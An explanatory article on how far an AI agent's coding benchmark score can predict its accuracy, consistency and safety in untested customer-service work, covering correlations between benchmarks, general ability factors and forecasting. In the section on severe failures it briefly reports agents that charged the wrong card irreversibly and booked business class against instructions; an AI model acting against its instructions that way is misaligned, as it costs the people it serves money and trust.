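# Inferring performance in an unmeasured domain from a high score in a related one

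## What is being inferred, and from what

Developers, buyers and regulators get most of what they know about an AI system's abilities from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. People want to use these systems for far more kinds of work than any set of benchmarks covers, so they routinely use a score on one kind of work to predict performance on another where nobody has tried the system. Employers make the same kind of inference about people when they hire on an aptitude test, and psychologists worked out much of the vocabulary for judging such inferences. The inference is often good, but how far it can be trusted depends on exactly what someone concludes from the score.

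Suppose an airline wants software that can rebook passengers' flights, issue refunds and cancel tickets. A supplier offers it an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act. Nobody has tested this agent on customer service, but it scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. According to SWE-bench, human annotators checked the problems for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. Real models have scored about this high. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived table of results from 1 September, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 96%.

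Coding is the source domain, where the system has been tested. Customer service is the target domain, where the airline wants to judge the system but has no test of it. Within either domain, an evaluator can separately score several dimensions of performance, such as accuracy, consistency across attempts, and safety. The reference systems are other agents that have already been tested in both domains, and they are the only direct source of information on how performance in the two domains is related.

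The supplier's 97% is a score on a particular task by a particular metric, and any claim about passengers is an inference from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

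### Four claims from one score

The supplier might mean any of four things by pointing to the coding score. A ranking claim is that the agent will do better at customer service than most of its rivals. A level claim is that it will resolve a specific share of requests, say about 90%. A threshold claim is that it will resolve at least as many as the airline requires, say 85%. A severe-failure claim is that it will almost never do anything costly and irreversible, perhaps less than once in ten thousand conversations.

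Suppose the airline now runs a trial with the agent and four rivals (the numbers are invented). The agent resolves 74% of requests and the best rival 70%. In 2,000 conversations, the agent charges the wrong card six times. The ranking claim was true, but the level claim was off by 16 points, the agent missed the threshold, and severe failures were about thirty times as frequent as the airline could accept. A ranking only compares systems with one another, so the best of the five may still perform poorly.

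In an undated OpenAI chart comparing five of its models, o3 scored highest on both SWE-bench Verified, with 69.1%, and the retail part of τ-bench, with 70.4%. The retail test simulates an agent that talks to customers and changes records in a database. A shop that used the SWE-bench scores to choose among the five would have picked the one with the highest retail score, but o3 would still have fallen short if the shop required 85% on the retail test.

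Even the ranking claim can have little support when the source scores are close together. On a set of 500 programming problems, scores of 97.0% and 96.2% differ by only four problems, which is weak evidence about which of two agents would do better in customer service.

An error that makes a level claim wrong may not affect a threshold claim. If the supplier forecasts 90% and the agent delivers 86%, the forecast was wrong, but an airline with a threshold of 85% still made the right decision. If the threshold were 88%, the same four-point error would reverse the decision. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) add in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold doesn't reflect the consequences of getting the case wrong. The result also depends on the scoring rule. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-relations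 software, a run passes only if the agent took the required actions in the required order, left the records in the right state and caused no forbidden side effects. An agent that resolves 90% of requests under a looser rule could score well below 90% on this test.

Severe failures are the hardest to infer from a score, because an average hides them. The examples in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) include an agent that charged the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment, and another that booked business class against its instructions. In an accuracy figure, each of these counts as one failed task, the same as a polite refusal to help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look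 fine on average. A benchmark can also be too small to rule out rare disasters. Even within coding, the source domain, an agent that got through all 500 problems without a disaster could still, at 95% confidence, cause one in up to about 0.6% of tasks, which is sixty times the airline's limit.

### Domain and dimension

An inference from a score can extend to another domain, another dimension, both, or neither. The grid here shows these four cases for an agent with a coding accuracy score.

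| | Same dimension: accuracy | Different dimension: safety |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain: coding | Will the agent solve new coding problems of this kind? | Will it leave alone the files it has no permission to delete? |
| Different domain: customer service | Will it resolve passengers' requests? | Will it avoid charging the wrong card? |

The top left cell is ordinary benchmarking. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a claim in this cell mainly requires evidence that the test problems cover the relevant material and that the test conditions resemble those of use. Moving down to customer service also requires evidence that the coding score predicts the customer-service score. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. They give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a modest step to infer that the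 system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a much larger one to infer that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning, which the Olympiad score does little to support.

Inferring a different dimension of performance from a high score can be just as unreliable, even when the tasks stay the same. For example, two agents can both average 90% when one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and the other has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure that distinguishes them, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. For eight attempts, it is 90% for the first agent and 43% (0.9⁸) for the second. Accuracy and consistency can also be only loosely related in real agents. On the same benchmark's airline tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the same consistency score,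 0.76, to agents with accuracies of 32.1%, 59.2% and 80.8%.

If the airline reads the 97% as a sign that the agent is safe with passengers' money, it is inferring safety in customer service from accuracy in coding. This changes both the domain and the property being judged, so the airline needs a reason to think that what holds in coding holds in customer service, and a separate reason to think that accurate agents are safe. There is some reason to be more confident in inferring customer-service accuracy from coding accuracy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that tests of different capabilities tend to rank models similarly, while tests with the same safety label often give conflicting results.

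The way people use coding agents makes inferring performance in other domains from coding scores look safer than it is. A programmer usually reads the code before it takes effect, so a bad suggestion wastes some time. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with unattended customer service, where the agent's output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable for unattended customer service.

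### Evidence and substitutes

None of this makes the coding score worthless. Evidence for a claim is whatever changes the probability of the claim, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim about the target and E for the score in the source:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

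The odds that the claim is true after seeing the score equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a score occurs when the claim is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way.

The same score can support one claim much more than another, as some invented numbers show. Before learning the coding score, the airline gives the agent a 20% chance of resolving 85% of requests, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that 80% of agents that reach this threshold have coding scores this high, as do 20% of those that miss it. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 1 to 1 and the probability to 50%. The airline also starts at 20% for the claim that the agent will avoid severe failures, but high coding scores are nearly as common among agents that cause such failures (50%) as among those that don't (60%).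 The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.2, and the probability rises only to 23%.

A likelihood ratio falls towards 1 whenever something other than the relevant ability could have produced the score. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. On those images, a model that detects tubes scores about as well as one that detects collapsed lungs, so a high score barely helps to distinguish the two.

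A score has to meet a different standard to substitute for direct measurement, which means testing the system on tasks from the target domain itself. It can do so only if, once the score is known, the results of such a test would not change the decision. The airline's coding score, which left the probability at 50%, does not meet this standard. Suppose a bad deployment would lose the airline three times what a good one would gain, so it should deploy only if the probability is above 75%. Based on the coding score alone, it would decline. But suppose it ran a trial and got a good result that was ten times as likely from an agent that clears the performance threshold as from one that does not. The odds would rise from even to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, and the airline would deploy. The trial is therefore still worth running, even though the coding score multiplied the odds by four.

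Now give the same agent, at the same 50%, to a back office where a clerk reads every draft before it goes out. A useless agent costs a few hours there, so the manager would adopt it at anything above 10%. A bad result in a short trial, five times as likely if the agent cannot do the job, would bring the odds down to 1 to 5, about 17%, and she would adopt it anyway. For her the trial is pointless. Without the coding score it would not have been: the same bad result would have taken her from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 20, below 5%, and stopped her. (Both calculations assume that, once it is settled whether the agent can do the job, its coding score gives no further hint of how the trial will go.)

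Whether a score can substitute for direct measurement depends on both the score and the decision, especially the consequences of a mistake. This fits the advice of Salaudeen and colleagues, who call for stringent conditions and independent replication where a wrong claim could do serious harm, and lighter evidence where little is at stake. They consider direct measurement ideal in both cases but acknowledge that it is often impossible.

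### Why one score predicts another

People mean two different things when they say that coding ability "transfers" to other work. Predictive transfer means that a score in one domain helps to predict the score in another, whatever the cause. Training transfer means that training in one domain improves performance in another. The airline relies on predictive transfer, because it only wants to know what the agent's existing score implies and is not going to train the agent on more code.

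Prediction across systems and training transfer can each occur without the other. If large models are better than small ones at both coding and customer service, a coding score will predict a customer-service score even if coding practice never improves customer service. If coding practice raised every system's customer-service score by the same ten points, and every developer gave its systems the same amount of practice, training transfer would occur but would not help distinguish one system from another. A developer who trains hard on one narrow set of coding problems may raise a system's coding score without changing its customer-service score. The prediction then fails for that system, although it held for all the reference systems.

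Researchers usually summarize predictive transfer with a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | τ-bench Retail (customer service) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| o3-mini | 49.3% | 57.6% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. o3 is first and o3-mini is last in both columns, while o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b swap second and third place. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. For these four systems, the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

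A high correlation across only four systems is weak evidence, because a rank correlation of 0.8 or more would occur one time in six even if the second column were in random order. A correlation also doesn't measure level, so subtracting 30 points from every retail score would leave both correlations unchanged. A high correlation is therefore relevant to the ranking claim, but the level and threshold claims remain open without the scores themselves.

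The fifth model in the chart, gpt-oss-20b, scored 60.7% on coding. A reader with only the table would place it just below gpt-oss-120b and expect a retail score in the mid-sixties, but it scored 54.8%, below the other four models. Including it leaves the rank correlation at 0.8 but lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.91 to 0.70. Five models from one developer are too few to establish how coding and customer service performance are related, and a proper estimate needs many more reference systems.

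When researchers compare many tests instead of two, they often find that most of the correlations are positive and that a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation across all of them. It is roughly a system's overall standing across tests, like that of a pupil who is strong in most subjects. It is less clear what lies behind this factor in AI systems. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores appears to be largely a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart in studies of human abilities. A general factor gives the airline good reason to expect some competence from a strong coder in an untested domain, but by definition it excludes whatever is specific to customer service, such as holding to a refund policy while a passenger argues.

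A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A coding benchmark lacks it if systems can score well by remembering published solutions. A test can still be useful for prediction when people disagree about what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that Olympiad scores might be valid predictors of results in college algebra, even while people dispute whether the scores reflect mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition.

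## Estimating how closely two domains go together

To estimate how closely performance in coding and customer service is related, an evaluator collects as many reference systems as possible, ranks them on both tests and computes the rank correlation. Interpreting the result is harder, because a correlation of 0.8 may reflect a real link between the two kinds of work or may come mostly from which systems happened to be in the sample.

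Ranks are better than raw scores for estimating how closely two domains go together. As ability increases, benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten near 100%. If one test is much harder than the other, the two sets of scores will follow a curve even when both depend on the same ability. The curve doesn't affect a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores.

The main practical problem is missing scores. Evaluators rarely run every system on every benchmark, and nobody will have run a whole set of agents on the airline's own refund rules and booking software. The airline therefore has to use a public test such as τ-bench as a stand-in. Any difference between that test and the airline's own work adds error that the correlation doesn't reflect.

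Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has computed these correlations for 15 benchmarks, which it sorted by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. It kept only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation over all pairs was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category the median was 0.79, and for two in different categories it was 0.68. (The web page mentions 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the last two figures. Epoch AI's newsletter confirms 15 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.)

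A test score therefore predicts performance in another category almost as well as in its own. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution and two models are picked at random, the model with the higher score on one test will also have the higher score on the other about 80% of the time if the tests are in the same category, and about 75% of the time if they aren't. This is encouraging for the airline, although customer service wasn't one of the categories. The figures for individual pairs of benchmarks are much less certain than the medians, since a pair may have only five models in common.

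### The range of reference systems

The models in this data differ widely in age, and Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations. Its results for METR's Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so comparisons like this raise the correlation without showing whether models that are good at coding are also good at anything else in particular. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in strength that different tests can rank them differently.

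The invented scores below show how large the effect can be.

| Agent | Released | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 12% | 20% |
| B | 2023 | 18% | 15% |
| C | 2024 | 35% | 38% |
| D | 2024 | 41% | 33% |
| E | 2026 | 78% | 71% |
| F | 2026 | 81% | 66% |
| G | 2026 | 84% | 74% |
| H | 2026 | 86% | 69% |

The rank correlation between coding and customer service scores is 0.83 across all eight agents but zero among the four from 2026. Coding scores would not help an airline choose among those four. For example, the best coder, H, comes third in customer service. The 0.83 describes how well a coding score separates a 2023 agent from a 2026 one, so an airline could still rely on it when deciding whether to replace a 2023 agent with a current one.

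The reference systems should therefore span about the same range of ability as the systems the decision is about. But a narrower range usually leaves fewer systems, and a correlation based on only four is of little use. An alternative is to keep the whole set and remove the effect of age statistically.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared the correlations between tests before and after removing the effect of release date, using published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analyses use the 19 models with results on all five of a core set of tests, or the 22 with results on four of them. For each test, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores,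 depending on the test. Removing it lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71.

So general progress over time produces some of the correlation, but a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in maths also tends to be ahead in coding. The 0.71 may still be somewhat too high for the airline's purposes, because progress on a benchmark is rarely steady, so a straight line doesn't remove the whole trend, and because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

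A large number of reference systems can also make a correlation look more certain than it is. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and notes that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. Ten versions of one model mostly repeat the same observation, so a correlation over these entries is much less certain than one over 4,000 independent models. It also gives extra weight to whichever originals have the most versions.

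### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Principal component analysis is one way to measure the strength of a general factor. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across systems. Each later component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier components.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first principal component accounted for about half the variance in scores. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive weights of similar size. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science and 0.19 for a test of very hard maths problems.

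The next component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models with high values on it did better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced maths than their general ability would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Customer service is also an agentic task, so two models of equal general ability could differ in how well they serve the airline's customers. But the evidence for this component is thin. The analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3, so newer models may not fit the pattern, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

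The same essay gives two possible explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of this work at once, and the scores rise together. AlphaGo is an example of the contingent case, since it played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models are an example of the deep case, since they learned from ordinary web text and beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

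The two explanations predict nearly the same correlations on familiar benchmarks and in work developers already train for, such as ordinary customer service. Their predictions differ for a task no developer has worked on. Suppose the airline's agent has to use an in-house booking system with its own command language, which appears in no model's training data. If there is one deep ability, better coders should also be better at learning this system, and the correlation should be about as high as it is elsewhere. If the correlations exist only because developers work on everything at once, a coding score should be almost no help in predicting how well a model uses the booking system.

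The most direct way to tell them apart would be to give many models an unusual test none of them could have seen, and check whether the results follow general ability. Epoch AI proposes this but notes two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about aren't a fair sample. A developer could avoid both problems by training copies of one model only on code and checking whether their scores on unrelated tests rise, as they should if there is one deep ability.

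The evidence so far is indirect. The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent explanation, since a developer that concentrated on agentic coding got models that were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one general ability were enough for all of them. But that spending would also make sense if training on one industry's tasks improved performance in many others.

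Krakauer's analysis over time could be further evidence for the contingent explanation. He divided the models by release date and computed the first component separately for each period, using four tests of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
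| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are specialising. Until early 2024, developers mostly improved their models by making them bigger, which helped with everything. They then began training models to reason at length before answering, which helped more on some tests than on others. This interpretation may be right, but the last period contains only four models, and he accepts that the data cannot confirm it. The decline could also have arisen because the best models were near the top of several of these tests by late 2024, so the remaining differences between them were small and partly due to chance. That would lower the correlations, as it does among the four newest agents in the invented table. When he instead added models one at a time to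 a growing pool, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

The factor analysis by Hardy and colleagues helps clarify what the general factor consists of. Using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, they compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which every answer depends on a general factor, common to all the benchmarks, and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. The factor specific to a test of broad knowledge also rose with size, but those specific to two tests of hard reasoning barely did. So larger models did better on the reasoning tests mainly because they scored higher on the general factor.

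This fits the deep explanation reasonably well, since making a model larger doesn't target any one ability. But after controlling for general ability, size had no clear effect on instruction following, while training the model to follow instructions had a large one. Models with that training also did worse on a test of looser reasoning than their general ability would predict. How well an agent follows a refund policy may therefore depend more on this training than on its general ability.

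Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor alone. The new order was similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The ranking method mattered most among the leading systems, which are the ones buyers usually choose from.

### Why the correlations are higher than in people

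People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the pattern is weaker than in AI systems. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac give an average correlation between human tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. For 591 language models on 12 tests, they found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They got this sample by removing near copies from an initial 3,862 models, and two larger samples gave similar results.

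Part of the gap comes from differences in test reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from chance. The median reliability for the language-model tests was 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac put a widely used human intelligence test at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, because people get tired and lose concentration. When two tests are equally reliable, the correlation between their scores is the underlying correlation multiplied by their reliability. Dividing the observed correlations by reliability gives underlying correlations of roughly 0.75 for the models and 0.61 for people, so on these figures reliability explains a little under half of the gap.

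The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. None of the 12 tests required spatial reasoning, which most thorough tests of human intelligence include, and similar tests correlate more strongly. But even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another.

Another likely cause is the range of model sizes in the sample, from a few hundred million parameters to tens of billions. Larger models tended to have higher general ability. Similarly, if a school gave the same tests to pupils aged six to sixteen, the older children would do better at everything, and the tests would correlate far more than they would among children of one age. A buyer comparing several large, recent models should expect a correlation well below 0.73, because those models differ less in general ability.

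### Holding general ability fixed

A partial correlation measures whether, among systems of equal general ability, the better coders are also better at customer service. Write x for coding, y for customer service and g for general ability:

$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

The numerator of the partial correlation is the correlation between coding and customer service minus the correlation they would have if general ability were their only connection. Suppose coding and customer service correlate at 0.70, and each correlates with general ability at 0.80. The partial correlation is then (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17.

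The same numbers show why a score can be informative on its own yet add little to what is already known. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Coding scores alone account for 49% of the variation in customer service performance, and general ability alone accounts for 64%. Together they account for 65%, so the coding score adds only one percentage point once general ability is known.

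Real data can show an even sharper drop. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models that can read images of documents on 13 tasks, including copying out text, translating, summarising and picking out names. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 when the model's average score on the other tasks was held fixed.

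After adjusting for general ability, the average partial correlation was 0.38 between tasks in the same family, such as two kinds of transcription, and 0.07 between tasks from different families. Before the adjustment, the category seemed to matter little, since Epoch AI's figures were 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. General ability raises all of the correlations so much that it hides the difference between related and unrelated tasks. This difference becomes important once the systems are about equally able.

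Three of the 45 models were specialists in transcription, and they show how poorly a source score can predict performance in another domain. Nanonets-OCR-s scored 81.8 out of 100 for copying text, one of the best results, but only 19.7 for picking out names and 32.8 for translation. dots.ocr scored 75.6 for copying text but 0.3 for picking out names, because it answered every request with a description of the page's layout. Though few, these specialists will have lowered some of the partial correlations. General-purpose models can be uneven as well. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came seventh overall and first in translation, but twenty-seventh in transcribing text with its headings and tables intact.

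How an analyst holds general ability fixed can affect the answer. Krakauer subtracted the first component of five tests from those same five tests, and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the first component gave the five tests nearly equal weight, so subtracting it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to about zero. If a model is above its own average on one test, it must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so Krakauer's average isn't evidence that models trade one ability for another. The individual pairs are still of some interest, because competition maths and graduate science stayed positively correlated at 0.59. Gabburo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by measuring general ability on the other tasks.

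Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, applied a stricter test to commonsense reasoning. They gave 23 models four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight tasks that ought to need common sense, such as working out what a speaker is implying. Some of the plain correlations were high. For example, scores on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, correlated at 0.88 with scores on a task about characters who believe something false. They then controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because with so many pairs a few would look significant by chance. None of the partial correlations was significant after this correction.

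That doesn't rule out a remaining link. With 23 models and several quantities held fixed, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The study also included a more practical check, which fitted a prediction to five of the six model families and tested it on the sixth. Adding the commonsense scores helped a great deal on two of the eight tasks. On the false-belief task, the share of variation explained rose from below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 48%. On a task about physical events in short stories, it rose from 4% to 45%. The study suggests that these two tasks gained most because they are the most similar to the commonsense benchmarks. For the other six tasks, the gains were smaller, depended on the scoring rule or didn't appear at all.

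Benchmarks and tasks matched by topic, such as social reasoning, correlated less on average than unmatched ones, so topic labels were a poor guide to where the scores would help. To judge whether a source score adds something beyond general ability, an evaluator should therefore look at what the two tests require a system to do rather than at their topic labels.

If the airline knows only that the agent scored 97% on coding, the score is good evidence of high general ability, and so of some competence in customer service. The score will add little if the airline already has a broad measure of the agent's ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates this index from 41 benchmarks, giving models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. If two agents both score 97% on coding but one has a much higher index, the airline should expect that agent to be better at customer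 service. The other agent's coding score may come from training aimed at coding.

### When the systems hardly differ in general ability

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) came close to removing differences in general ability by design, rather than by calculating a partial correlation. The study focused on Basque, a language with few speakers and little text online. Sainz, Perez and colleagues trained 17 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations of Basque text and instructions in English and Basque, then tested them in Basque, English and Spanish. About 1,680 Basque speakers also wrote their own requests and compared the answers of two models at a time, making nearly 13,000 judgements. The study also included a larger Llama version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

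The average score on the Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the users' preferences. The English benchmarks had a positive but not statistically significant correlation, and the Spanish ones had none. Some English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque often made its other languages worse. Many of these were the same tests as the Basque ones in translation, so a close match in subject and format was not enough to make scores a good guide to preferences. Since most of the models were versions of one original, they differed mainly in how they had learned Basque, which English and Spanish scores contain little information about.

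One English test was an exception. Scores on the English version of BertaQA's section on Basque culture predicted users' preferences about as well as scores on the Basque version. The authors think this is because users asked many questions about local matters. If so, the test's subject made it a better guide than most English tests, even though it wasn't in Basque.

General ability still helps in Basque. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model without the extra Basque training averaged 68% on the main Basque benchmarks, compared with 62% for the best 8-billion-parameter version that had it. But the larger model scored 54% on questions about local culture, against 66% for the best of the smaller models, and 44% on a test of Basque language proficiency, against 53%. General ability did not make up for knowledge that the model had never had a chance to learn, and an airline's own fare and refund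 rules are knowledge of the same kind.

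## Turning a source score into a forecast

A correlation describes a whole set of systems, but the airline wants a forecast for one agent. A short calculation uses the correlation to turn that agent's source score into a best guess with a range around it.

Forecasting is simplest when both scores are standardised, which puts them on the same scale. To standardise a score, an evaluator subtracts the reference systems' average score and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. A standardised score of 0 is average, and 2 is two standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about 2.3% of systems score above 2.

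Write x for an agent's standardised coding score, y for its standardised customer-service score and r for the correlation between the two across the reference systems. A straight-line forecast has the form bx, and the best slope b is the one with the smallest average squared error. Standardised scores have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and the average of xy is r, so

$$\text{average of }(y-bx)^2=1-2br+b^2$$

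This is smallest when b equals r, and the squared error that remains is 1 − r². The forecast is therefore

$$\text{expected }y=r\,x,\qquad\text{residual spread}=\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The residual spread is the standard deviation of the actual target scores around the forecast.

Suppose r = 0.68, Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories. This is only an illustration, because Epoch's figure is a rank correlation and the formula needs an ordinary one. The difference is small if scores are normally distributed, since a rank correlation of 0.68 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.70. An agent 2 standard deviations above average in coding has an expected customer-service score 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 standard deviations above average. The residual spread is √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so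 the 95% range runs from about −0.08 to 2.80.

Knowing the coding score raises the agent's chance of being above average in customer service from 50% to about 97%. The chance that the agent exceeds 2 in customer service, and so stands out there as much as it does in coding, rises from 2.3% to about 19%.

To put this in percentages, suppose the reference agents average 77% on coding and 65% on customer service, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each (the numbers are again invented). The supplier's 97% is then 2 standard deviations above the coding average, and the airline's threshold of 85% is 2 standard deviations above the customer service average. The forecast for customer service is 78.6%, with a range from 64% to 93%. The coding score makes it almost certain that the agent is better than average at customer service. It also multiplies the odds of clearing the threshold by ten,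 which is strong evidence, but those odds started so low that the agent will probably still miss it.

The airline wanted a 75% chance of success before deploying an agent. On these numbers, an agent would need a coding score 3.7 standard deviations above average to reach that. This would be a score of 114%, which is impossible, so a coding score alone could not justify deployment.

### Regression to the mean

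Whenever r is between 0 and 1, the forecast for a high scorer is above average but closer to average than the source score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An agent at the top of a coding test usually got there through a mix of general ability, strengths that matter only in coding, and some luck with the particular problems. General ability carries over to customer service, but the rest mostly doesn't.

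The effect works in both directions. Agents that score 2 in customer service average 1.36 in coding, so a lower forecast for customer service doesn't mean that it is harder or that good coders have some hidden weakness. The effect also applies to weak agents. An agent 2 standard deviations below average in coding has an expected score of −1.36 in customer service, so it will probably be poor at that too, but not as far below average. A buyer who picks the best coder and gets a merely good customer-service agent hasn't necessarily made a mistake or been misled by the supplier.

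The pull towards the average is much stronger when the airline already knows its candidates' general ability. In Gabburo and colleagues' study of document-reading models, the average correlation between tasks fell to 0.09 once general ability was held fixed. A coding score of 2 now means that the agent codes far better than other agents of the same general ability, but with r = 0.09, its expected customer-service score relative to those agents is only 0.18.

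| Correlation | Forecast for a source score of 2 | 95% range | Chance of being above average | Chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source score | 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.09 | 0.18 | −1.77 to 2.13 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 0.68 | 1.36 | −0.08 to 2.80 | 97% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.95 to 2.65 | over 99.9% | 32% |

With a correlation of 0.09, the range is almost as wide as it would be without the coding score. Even with a correlation of 0.90, which is higher than most correlations between benchmarks, the agent has only about a one in three chance of standing out as much in the target as in the source. That chance is less than a half for any correlation below 1.

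### When the formula fails

These figures assume that the two scores are linearly related, that the errors around the line are normally distributed with the same spread at every source score, and that the agent comes from the same population as the reference systems.

A straight-line fit is doubtful near the top of a test, where scores flatten out. A common remedy is to replace each percentage with the logarithm of its odds, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

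Non-normal errors matter most for claims about the worst cases, which worry buyers most. If most agents score close to the forecast but a few score far from it, the forecast can be right on average while its 95% range understates how bad the worst cases could be.

The assumption about the population is the easiest to break without noticing. If the supplier trained its agent much harder on coding than the developers of the reference agents trained theirs, the customer service forecast will be too high. Choosing the agent because it had the best score out of many has a similar effect.

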